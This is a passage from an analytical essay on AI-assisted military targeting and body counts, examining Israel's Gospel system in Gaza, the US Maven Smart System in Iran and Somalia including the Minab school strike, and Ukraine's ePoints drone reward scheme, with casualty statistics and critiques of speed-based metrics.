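The timing suggests that the software did not cause the change in rules. The leadership issued its order on the first afternoon of the war, before the bank had run low. Half of the targets struck in the first five days (1,329) were what the military calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Israel had been bombing such targets since 2014, before Gospel existed, though on a much smaller scale. A former intelligence official told +972 that anyone who wanted to turn a tower into a target could find some link to Hamas in it.

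The 2021 war also suggests that having Gospel does not by itself produce a faster campaign. The military first used the software in that war, under stricter rules, and struck 136 targets a day, fewer than in 2008 or 2012. This is an imperfect test because the software was new and Israel's aims were more limited.

The 2014 war in Gaza killed more than 2,250 people in 51 days, or about 44 a day. By 11 November 2023, 11,078 people had been killed in the new war, according to UN data, or about 308 a day, seven times the 2014 rate. The military was striking about four times as many targets a day as in 2014, so nearly twice as many people were dying for each target. These ratios are only approximate because the deaths include fighters and people killed by ground forces.

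The number of targets and the deaths per target both depend partly on the rules. One would expect more deaths per target when officers may risk 20 civilians instead of five, give fewer warnings and use one-ton bombs. The increase in targets also required the order, because junior fighters at home had not usually been eligible. But listing tens of thousands of them by hand would have taken far longer, and officers told Kingsley that there were too many phone calls to follow without automated help. Where's Daddy probably also raised the deaths per target, because it directed strikes to places where families were.

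The fall in munitions use and deaths after the first two months is further evidence that the rules mattered. On 5 November 2023 the leadership halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger without special permission when striking junior fighters who posed no immediate threat. By late January officers needed permission for nearly all such strikes. The military's use of bombs and other munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. Reported deaths fell from roughly 7,500 a month in the first two months to about 2,500 a month over the following year. The military still had the software, but other things had changed as well, including a shortage of munitions and pressure from allies, so the tighter rules do not explain the whole decline.

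Software may have influenced the order in a way that these comparisons cannot detect. A leadership that knows its staff can find only a few hundred people has little reason to authorise strikes on 30,000. Kochavi had been boasting about the machine for months, and the generals who wrote the order probably expected it to produce enough targets. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant says the problem "is what the AI lets militaries do".

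Sylvia holds that failures of accuracy "must be blamed solely on human choices". That is a fair judgement of responsibility, since people chose the cut-off, accepted the error rate and shortened the reviews. It is slightly too strong as an account of causes, because the same order would probably have led to strikes on fewer homes without the software. Determining the software's effect properly would require records of which strikes began with an algorithm, which the military may not have if its own reports did not make the distinction.

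### Counting dead fighters

Kochavi had also directed field commanders to assess the number of enemies killed and objectives destroyed at the end of each phase of combat, as well as the ground they had taken, according to *How a Culture Shift in the Israeli Military Helps Explain Gaza’s Death Toll* (2024) in *Foreign Policy*. After 7 October the military regularly announced how many Hamas fighters it had killed. Gaza has no stable front line either, so the appeal of such a count is understandable.

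Supporters of the campaign have used the totals as evidence of success. The BESA Center (2024), an Israeli research institute, cited 17,000 dead militants that November. About 45,000 deaths had been reported by December, which would mean about 1.6 civilians killed for each militant. The institute compared the result favourably with the battle against Islamic State in Mosul, for which it gave a range of three to ten civilians per militant.

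The military's internal records listed far fewer dead fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 a classified database listed about 8,900 militants as dead, 7,330 of them with certainty. Over 53,000 people had died by then, which would make 83 percent of them civilians, or about five for each fighter. This ratio is within the range the BESA Center gave for Mosul, so the favourable comparison depends on which count of fighters is right.

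The database covers only people whom the military could name. It would miss a fighter who died unidentified under a building, so 83 percent may be too high, but a count of 17,000 dead fighters would still give 68 percent. The fighters' ranks are a better indication of what the strikes achieved than the total number killed. The military believed it had killed between 100 and 300 of the 750 senior Hamas members in the database, and the vast majority of the dead fighters were junior.

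Some of the gap probably came from how units reported deaths. As in Vietnam, a unit could improve its record by changing the description of someone already dead. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* quotes an intelligence source as saying that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The source said that, going by one brigade's reports, Israel would have killed 200 percent of the Hamas operatives in the area. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) reports that a retired general told the same investigation there was "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and events on the ground.

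The sociologist Yagil Levy argues in *The logic of body counting* (2025) that body counts begin as a measure of progress and then acquire other uses, such as encouraging killing and demonstrating resolve. They can also signal restraint, by presenting the dead as fighters whom soldiers meant to kill rather than as civilians. That makes how each body is classified more important than the total. Israel dismissed the Gaza health ministry's death figures for much of the war, but Levy writes in *Israel's denial of the widespread killing in Gaza was a strategic choice* (2026) that it has recently accepted them as credible. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, so the number of dead fighters still depends largely on the military's own count.

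## What has faster targeting brought the United States?

The United States began using AI to speed up targeting because it had too few analysts, whereas Israel did so because it had too few targets. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never viewed. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to have computers screen the video first. Google helped at the start but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner.

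Project Maven is still the name of the wider programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images. Staffs use those models, and much else, through a software platform called Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and explains what the software is meant to do, but not how often the software is wrong.

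### How Maven Smart System works

Maven puts data from many sources on one map, and in 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 of them. Staffs use drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, they sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different locations.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person confirms or corrects the label. If the user selects the box, another algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

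This ranking compares ways of attacking a target, so it does not help anyone judge whether the target is worth attacking. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the platform has also let commanders list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance since Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Nobody has said publicly how it scores importance.

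The language-model tools also answer questions about documents that staff upload, act as assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and let users build simple programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. One tool helps with requests to share intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process that software could speed up without adding targets. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers.

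Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Most American cameras were watching the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. If his account is true, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

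### What the speed figures count

The best-known claim about Maven's output comes from exercises held by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim is about processing targets, not how many were struck or how well they were chosen. The 20 also depended on people elsewhere who built the models and maintained the databases, so the true saving in labour was probably smaller than a hundredfold.

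The 2003 cell took 45 minutes to go from finding a target to assessing the strike, and Maven's first test took more than 12 hours, according to an opinion article from Baptist News Global. Once Maven had caught up, military leaders hoped to make 1,000 good battlefield decisions an hour. If the same 20 people made them all, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

According to CSIS, the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. Multiplying the 1,000 by five gives 5,000 a day, the same number Army officials told GAO they hoped to reach.

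The 1,000 is a count of targets struck, but the 100 and the 5,000 make sense only as counts of targets processed. American forces could already strike far more than 100 targets a day before Maven. If Admiral Cooper's comparison with the 2003 assault on Iraq holds for numbers of targets, it implies that they struck roughly 500 on the first day there. A language model can help a staff reach 5,000 by preparing five times as many target folders, but it cannot make aircraft fly five times as often.

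The opening day of a war is also a poor test of how fast software can find targets, because a force that chooses when to start can spend years building its target list. At least one entry on the US list for the first day in Iran was more than a decade old. That day mostly shows how quickly the United States could assign weapons to listed targets and launch them.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

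The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. On 8 April the White House announced that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare's summary of the announcement lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which together make up less than two-fifths of the total.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, suggested the aircraft or only displayed the strike on a map, so the figure doesn't show how many targets the United States would have missed without Maven.

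The White House categories are more informative than a bare total, because destroying an air-defence site matters more than striking an empty building. But they are still measures of performance. Measures of effectiveness would include how many missiles Iran could still launch each week, how long it took to repair a radar network, and how many tankers could pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz.

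By those standards, the public evidence is discouraging. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the strait, which was effectively under blockade. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had taken over. Iran might have done much more damage if the United States had struck fewer targets. The military has mainly published a count of targets struck, though it may also have classified assessments that show larger effects.

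The target list ran down here too. In July Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that it "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. Iran could plainly still fight. In mid-July Central Command reported that it had struck "dozens" of sites, including air-defence sites, on a sixth consecutive day of attacks. Its statement is reproduced beside *US Military Hasn't Conducted Standard Review of Intelligence Tied to Strike* (2026) on the Drudge Retort, a news aggregator. Iran may have repaired these air-defence sites, the Americans may have only just found them, or earlier strikes may have failed to destroy them. A running total of air-defence targets would rise in all three cases.

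Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Feldstein thinks an excessive focus on the number of targets struck has reduced the chance of a meaningful victory. This second claim is harder to establish, because the United States might have failed to coerce Iran with any list of targets if Iran's leaders were prepared to absorb the losses. Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Software that finds and matches targets efficiently isn't to blame for the lack of a strategy, though it can make that lack less obvious for a few weeks.

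### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during an attack on a neighbouring naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. *Old intelligence and AI?*, an *Independent* article reposted by Newswav, reports at least six precise strikes inside the compound and a seventh on the school. Just Security, an online law and security journal, describes more than one strike on the school and identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no country in the war except the United States is known to use.

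The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, a total of 182. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. According to Hudson, Iranian authorities have reported totals from 155 to more than 175. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports at least 175.

The school had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images show the two together in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that recent images also showed painted walls and sports fields. Anyone who looked at a current image with a little care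 would probably have questioned the target.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets. Central Command used outdated information from that database to create the coordinates for the strike, two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN, whose report KSL republished as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

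Bloomberg's sources say that an analyst reviewing possible targets noticed the change years earlier and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database, so the note never reached commanders. Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, relays this account for a Russian state outlet, which has an obvious interest in American mistakes. But one of CNN's sources gave a similar account, in which a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes and the findings did not reach the database. Maven's main promise is to bring scattered information together, but here the most important information was in a system that nobody had connected.

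*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that senior officials also received a more general warning. Three sources told CNN that messages in the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted these officials that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything in time, and the targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to CNN's text in Egypt Independent.

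This is the closest the public record on Minab comes to showing pressure for output. It rests on anonymous sources, none of whom describes a daily quota. Commanders may also have had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to a count, such as keeping the attack secret or catching Iran's leaders in a known place. Those reasons would apply much less to a naval compound that had been in the same place for over a decade. The twenty hypothetical reviewers in the earlier example, spending half an hour on each entry, could have rechecked 1,000 entries in just over two days. Commanders could also have struck the targets with recent intelligence first and left those with old intelligence until analysts had checked them, though this would have lowered the first day's total.

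#### Was AI at fault?

Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Lawfare blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. But O'Connor cites media reports of "an over-reliance on AI", and Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though Klare still considers AI's role unclear.

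These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No model had to misclassify the school as a barracks, because the database already listed the site as military, and an automated list could have included it by copying that entry. The school became a potential target because of the old entry and was still one on 28 February because of the decision to bypass the warnings. The alerts suggest that some of the software worked as it should. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

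AI may still have contributed to the strike. A staff that can process 1,000 targets a day will reach more of the old entries in its database than a staff that can process only 100, which has to leave most entries alone and would probably begin with those it knows best. Whether that happened in Minab depends on the compound's priority, which is not public.

Lewis also said the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In July CNN reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review of the strike, although one source said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. The military had done only an initial, more superficial review. The standard review seems to be the last and fullest stage of battle damage assessment. Without it, the same faults could remain in other entries while the campaign continued.

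A separate investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to press reports. Members of Congress demanded the full findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

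### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI generally makes strikes more or less accurate. The British monitoring group Airwars has tried a broader comparison in Somalia, where American forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for many years. *Maven's dawn*, the version of Shabibi's (2026) article that Airwars published, reports that Maven arrived there in December 2017, at a base used by US special forces. The table uses Airwars's counts for the two years on either side of that date, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

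| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

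The rate seems to have risen because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, not because the harmful strikes became deadlier. Airwars's figures imply about nine harmful strikes in the first period and at least 31 in the second, with fewer than three deaths per harmful strike in both. But with so few harmful strikes in the first period, chance alone could explain the rise in their share from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, a gap of about six percentage points with a standard error of more than five. The increase in the total number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

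Looser rules on strikes are an obvious alternative explanation for the increase. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not hurt civilians. Loosening that rule would be expected to allow more strikes and make each one more dangerous to civilians, which is the pattern in the table. Since the rules and the software changed at almost the same time, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

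Maven also may not have done much in Somalia at first. Lawfare reports that the special operators found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that it "may as well have been in a closet". How long it stayed disconnected is unclear. If it was off for much of the two years, the table mostly compares two periods without AI.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. *The Intercept*, which published his article with Airwars, acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. His main conclusion is that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reading of these figures, but they could not have revealed a modest benefit. If the software had prevented ten deaths while the new rules caused thirty, for example, the total would still have risen.

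A better study would compare strikes made under the same rules with and without AI. That would require a record of which strikes used AI, which the military may not have. In February 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars named as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When *The Independent* and Airwars investigated, Central Command said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes, according to *The Independent*'s *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

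Official figures for Somalia include too few civilian casualties to show whether the rate has changed. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two in more than a decade of operations there, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents recorded seven reports of attacks alleged to have killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. Some of those allegations may have been false, since Airwars and the military both have to judge events in places that few outsiders can reach.

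Public information has since become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command's official count shows at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, but that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm last year. The public can still follow the number of strikes but can learn almost nothing from it about their effects.

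### The case for speed

Some targets really do vanish if a staff is slow. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for an hour on average and is equally likely to leave in any minute. The chance that it is still there after $t$ minutes is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/60}$$

A staff that takes 12 hours, as Maven's first test did, has essentially no chance of catching the launcher. At 45 minutes, the speed of the 2003 cell, the chance is 47 percent, and at five minutes it is 92 percent. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, the improvement from 47 to 92 percent could save many lives, including civilian ones. Cutting the time from five minutes to one adds only six more points and removes most of the time anyone had to check who was standing nearby. The gain from speed therefore depends on how long the target stays in place, and it was close to zero for the compound in Minab.

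Analysts are also scarce, and some of their work is tedious. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

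If software cut collection time by nine-tenths, the same target would take about an hour and a quarter, including the same 18 minutes of analysis. The team could then process nearly eight times as many targets without shortening anyone's analysis, so CSIS may be right that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Alternatively, the team could process the same number of targets and spend about nine hours analysing each. Most staffs would presumably want some of both, but they have little reason to choose more analysis if their commanders count only targets.

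Some of the time saved could also go towards protecting civilians. The models that find vehicles could be used to find playgrounds too, and a program could hold back an old entry until someone had checked it against a recent image. Lewis says that militaries don't get such features because they "rarely ask for" them.

The most ambitious argument is that faster targeting shortens wars. American officials say that Maven lets them disable Iranian forces quickly and keep them from recovering. The argument has some merit. If an enemy can repair 50 radars a week, destroying 40 a week will never blind it, while destroying 100 might do so within a month. A slower campaign could then kill more people and achieve less. But faster targeting shortens a war only if the enemy cannot fight on without what it is losing, and if the attacker knows what it wants the enemy to do. The quick American successes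 that O'Connor lists, in Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War, all came decades before Maven, while the war in Iran was still going on after nine months.

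## Does Ukraine's points-for-kills system show that counting can work?

Ukraine gives its military units points for killing or disabling Russian soldiers and for hitting Russian equipment, and the units exchange the points for more drones. The scheme is officially called Army of Drones Bonus but is better known as ePoints. It resembles the contests that went badly in Vietnam and Colombia, but there are two large differences. Someone outside the unit checks video of each claim, and the enemy is a regular army that keeps attacking.

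After a strike, the unit uploads its footage to DELTA, the software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. Specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology agency, then check the claim (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a reprinted Washington Post report, describes a typical pair from April 2026. The attacking drone's camera shows a Russian soldier until the picture cuts out, and a surveillance drone then films his body lying still.

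If the claim passes, the unit receives points and can order drones, ground robots or jamming equipment from an online catalogue, Brave1 Market. The Defence Ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points earned (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). All the checking happens after the strike, so a slow check only delays a delivery. However, the check cannot prevent a mistaken strike, as reviewing a target folder beforehand can.

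By April 2026, about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units were taking part, and ePoints had delivered 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Brave1 Market as a whole had delivered around 500,000 items by early August, the end of its first year, and more than 774,000 by November. These figures imply that units received at least 455,000 items in 2026, though they may have bought some without points. The ordinary supply system continues alongside the market, so units with no points still get drones.

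### What a soldier is worth

The government keeps the point values secret, but some have become public. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, wrote on social media in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. Ma (2026), in *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia’s casualties and economic costs*, still gave that figure in August. Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that National Guard units had earned over 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. At about $115 a point, a unit would earn almost $1,400 worth of equipment for an infantryman.

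Officials change the values to steer effort:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier doubled |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | A drone operator becomes worth twice as much as an infantryman |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone becomes worth five times as much as a propeller-driven one |

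Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told the Post that conditions on the battlefield forced the first change. Drones were destroying Russian vehicles so quickly that Russia had pulled them back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead.

Raising a target's point value does not always lead crews to pursue it. Suppose a crew hits an infantryman with 40 percent of the drones it sends and a drone operator, who hides further back, with 15 percent. At 12 points for an infantryman and 24 for an operator, the crew earns an average of 4.8 points per drone sent at infantry and 3.6 per drone sent at operators. A crew that cared only about points would still target infantry unless officials raised an operator's value above 32 points. The December change probably works differently. Air-defence crews cannot choose which drones fly over them, but the new value gives them a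 reason to buy faster interceptors.

The evidence that behaviour followed the points is suggestive at best. Укрінформ's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* reports that drones and ground robots hit over 41,000 soldiers on verified video in October 2026, 1.6 times as many as a year earlier, which implies about 26,000 in October 2025, just after the point value doubled. The monthly figure rose to 35,000 in December, as one would expect if the new value worked. But it fell back to about 26,000 in February, with no reported cut in the value, and returned to 35,000 in March. Weather, foliage and the number of Russian assaults evidently matter at least as much as the points.

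The share of Ukraine's recorded hits that were on soldiers also fell, from about 23 percent of roughly 151,000 in March to about 16 percent of 257,264 in October. This may be because the scheme now covers more kinds of target, or because units have many more drones. Units do not appear to have abandoned other targets to pursue infantry.

A better test would use the dates in the table. If the December change works, interceptions of jet drones should rise relative to interceptions of propeller drones, after allowing for how many of each Russia launches. Comparing units inside and outside the scheme would be harder, because so few drone units have stayed out.

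### What video proves

Video would have helped at Pleiku, because a drone can film a body that no patrol could safely reach. Someone else can also check the claim later against the footage, which was impossible with a number radioed to Saigon. A unit would have to fake two recordings to invent a death.

The checkers are outside the unit that gains from the claim, but they are not fully independent. Brave1 devised the contest, and the ministry celebrates high totals. A published rejection rate would help outsiders judge how strict the checking is.

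Video also leaves much uncertain. A motionless man may be dead, unconscious or pretending. Two crews may film the same casualty from different angles and both claim him. A central archive makes such duplicates easier to find than they were in Vietnam, but someone has to check for them. Averre notes that a hit on equipment does not necessarily destroy it, so one truck could yield several hits, as in Laos.

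October's hits come to about 8,300 a day. If checking each one took five minutes, Brave1 would need around 86 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. There are signs of a backlog. In early November the ministry said drones had hit 27,829 soldiers from 1 to 25 October, but it later gave a figure of over 41,000 for the whole month. If both figures were complete, the remaining six days would have had about 2,200 hits a day, twice the earlier rate and close to the highest figure for *all* Russian losses on any day of the war. Much of the difference is probably claims that checkers approved late.

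Work that no camera records is harder to reward. Holding a trench, repairing a radio or training a new pilot earns nothing unless officials find a way to score it, and the multitask model described earlier predicts that such work will suffer. Officials seem to be aware of the problem. The October results include 598 people evacuated by ground robots, up by 105 from September, so the verified record covers more than destruction. But each addition of this kind counts only one more task, and other work remains unscored.

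Points can also send equipment to the wrong place. A good crew on a quiet but important stretch of front sees few Russians and earns little, while a crew facing daily assaults earns a lot. The second crew often does need more drones. But if Russia attacked the quiet stretch, the crews there would start with whatever the ordinary supply system had given them.

Rewarding units with equipment has one advantage over the leave, medals and money offered in Colombia, because a drone is of little private use to a soldier. A unit short of drones may still be tempted to exaggerate its kills, but mainly to get equipment it needs to fight.

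### Fifty thousand a month

In January 2026 the government set a goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month. President Volodymyr Zelensky called this the level at which Russia could no longer replace its losses, according to Ukrinform's *Russia must lose 50,000 occupiers per month*. This is the same idea as the crossover point that General Westmoreland pursued in Vietnam. Zelensky said losses could not be the "first and last" objective, and also asked for attacks on supply lines and better defence against drones.

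Accounts differ on whether the target of 50,000 a month counted only deaths. Ukrinform's *Enemy can be stopped by 50,000 casualties per month, effective defense management* quotes Fedorov as wanting to "kill 50,000 Russians per month" and saying that 35,000 had been killed the month before, all verified on video. Protz (2026), in *Ukraine aims to inflict up to 50,000 casualties on Russia per month*, reported the goal as casualties, a term that normally includes the wounded.

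The second reading is much more plausible. Fedorov's figure for March, also over 35,000, covered soldiers killed *or* heavily wounded. In October, the best month so far, fewer than 24,000 of the 41,000 soldiers hit on video died, so it is very unlikely that 35,000 died on video the previous December.

Whether Ukraine has reached the goal depends on which definition is used. The first row below comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026), and the other rows come from the verified drone count.

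| Count for October 2026 | Soldiers | Share of the 50,000 goal | Per square kilometre Russia captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and wounded, from all causes | 54,400 | 109% | 634 |
| Killed or wounded by drones, on verified video | over 41,000 | 82% | about 480 |
| Killed by drones, on verified video | nearly 24,000 | 48% | about 280 |

The last column relates to a second goal. On 21 May Fedorov said Ukraine's "strategic goal" was at least 200 enemy losses for every square kilometre of Russian advance (Mazurenko, 2026, *Ukrainian defence minister says Kyiv aims to inflict at least 200 Russian*). Russia captured about 86 square kilometres in October, so Ukraine exceeded that ratio however losses are defined.

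Dividing enemy losses by the land the enemy gains improves on a bare body count, because a unit cannot raise the ratio by killing people while the front collapses. But the ratio has no clear meaning in a month when the enemy loses ground overall, as in October, when Ukraine retook about 10 square kilometres more than it lost. Ukraine could also meet both goals exactly, with 50,000 enemy losses a month and 200 per square kilometre, while losing 250 square kilometres a month. That would be 3,000 a year, not far below the roughly 3,600 it lost in 2024.

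Fedorov attached consequences to numbers in general, saying in January that people who did not show "measurable results" could not stay in the system. *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July after six months in office. His successor was Yevhen Khmara, a former special forces commander in the security service, according to *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry* (Orlova, 2026). The website of the President of Ukraine lists Khmara's priorities as the front and strengthening the military, people, and the defence industry, with no number attached.

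The 50,000 goal nevertheless seems to have outlasted Fedorov, at least as a public benchmark. On 30 October, Yurii Fedorenko wrote in 24 Канал's *Ціна війни для росіян стає захмарною* (2026) that Ukraine had practically reached the ministry's goal and did not intend to lower it. Four days later, the ministry announced that October's total was a record.

In mid-August, Zelensky said he hoped for at least 30,000 Russian losses that month, according to 24 Канал's *Зеленський назвав цифру знищених окупантів, яку хоче побачити у серпні* (2026). This was probably not a retreat, because three days earlier, in 24 Канал's *Зеленский рассказал, сколько оккупантов теряет Россия в войне против Украины* (2026), he had used 30,000 to count only soldiers killed or too badly wounded to fight on. The ministry's broader total for August was 42,020.

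There is less evidence that the goal of 200 losses per square kilometre remained in place. In its November announcement, the ministry gives figures for both losses and land, but not for losses per square kilometre.

### Is attrition working?

Gian Gentile, a military historian, and Andrew Radin, a political scientist, argue that it is. In RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), published a week after Fedorov's dismissal, they write that most wars end when one side is exhausted rather than through a single decisive battle. Ulysses Grant wore down the Confederate army this way, and the German army collapsed in 1918 after four years of losses. Many analysts assumed attrition would favour Russia, which has over three times Ukraine's population. Gentile and Radin think Ukraine has turned attrition to its advantage by using cheap drones and good data to kill Russian soldiers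 faster, while long-range strikes on oil and gas facilities weaken the economy that pays for the war. They count ePoints among the tools that made this possible.

They describe Fedorov's goals as 200 "killed" per square kilometre and 50,000 soldiers "eliminated" a month, and say that Ukraine's defence industry is making both attainable. But they also put Russian deaths at over 300 a day. At close to that rate, about 9,000 soldiers would die in a month, so the goal of 50,000 could be within reach only if it included the wounded.

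Gentile and Radin acknowledge a difficulty with their argument. In one week of the 1968 Tet Offensive, about 350 Americans died in action. Russia loses nearly that many soldiers every day, with little effective opposition at home. If a government can absorb such losses, the number of dead does not show how close it is to giving up. The comparison with 1918 also has a weakness, because the Allies had a fresh American army arriving, while Ukraine is short of soldiers.

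Events since July have mostly gone as they expected. Russian losses rose each month from August to October, and Ukraine made a net gain of territory in October. A NATO official estimated September's losses at over 50,000 for Russia, up to 28,000 of them dead, and about 5,000 for Ukraine, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in h.ua's *НАТО оцінила вересневі втрати Росії у понад 50 тисяч осіб* (2026). Ukraine's own figure for Russian losses was lower, at 46,230. Bloomberg could not verify the NATO estimate, which may rely partly on Ukrainian data, but the estimate gives no sign that Kyiv is inflating its total.

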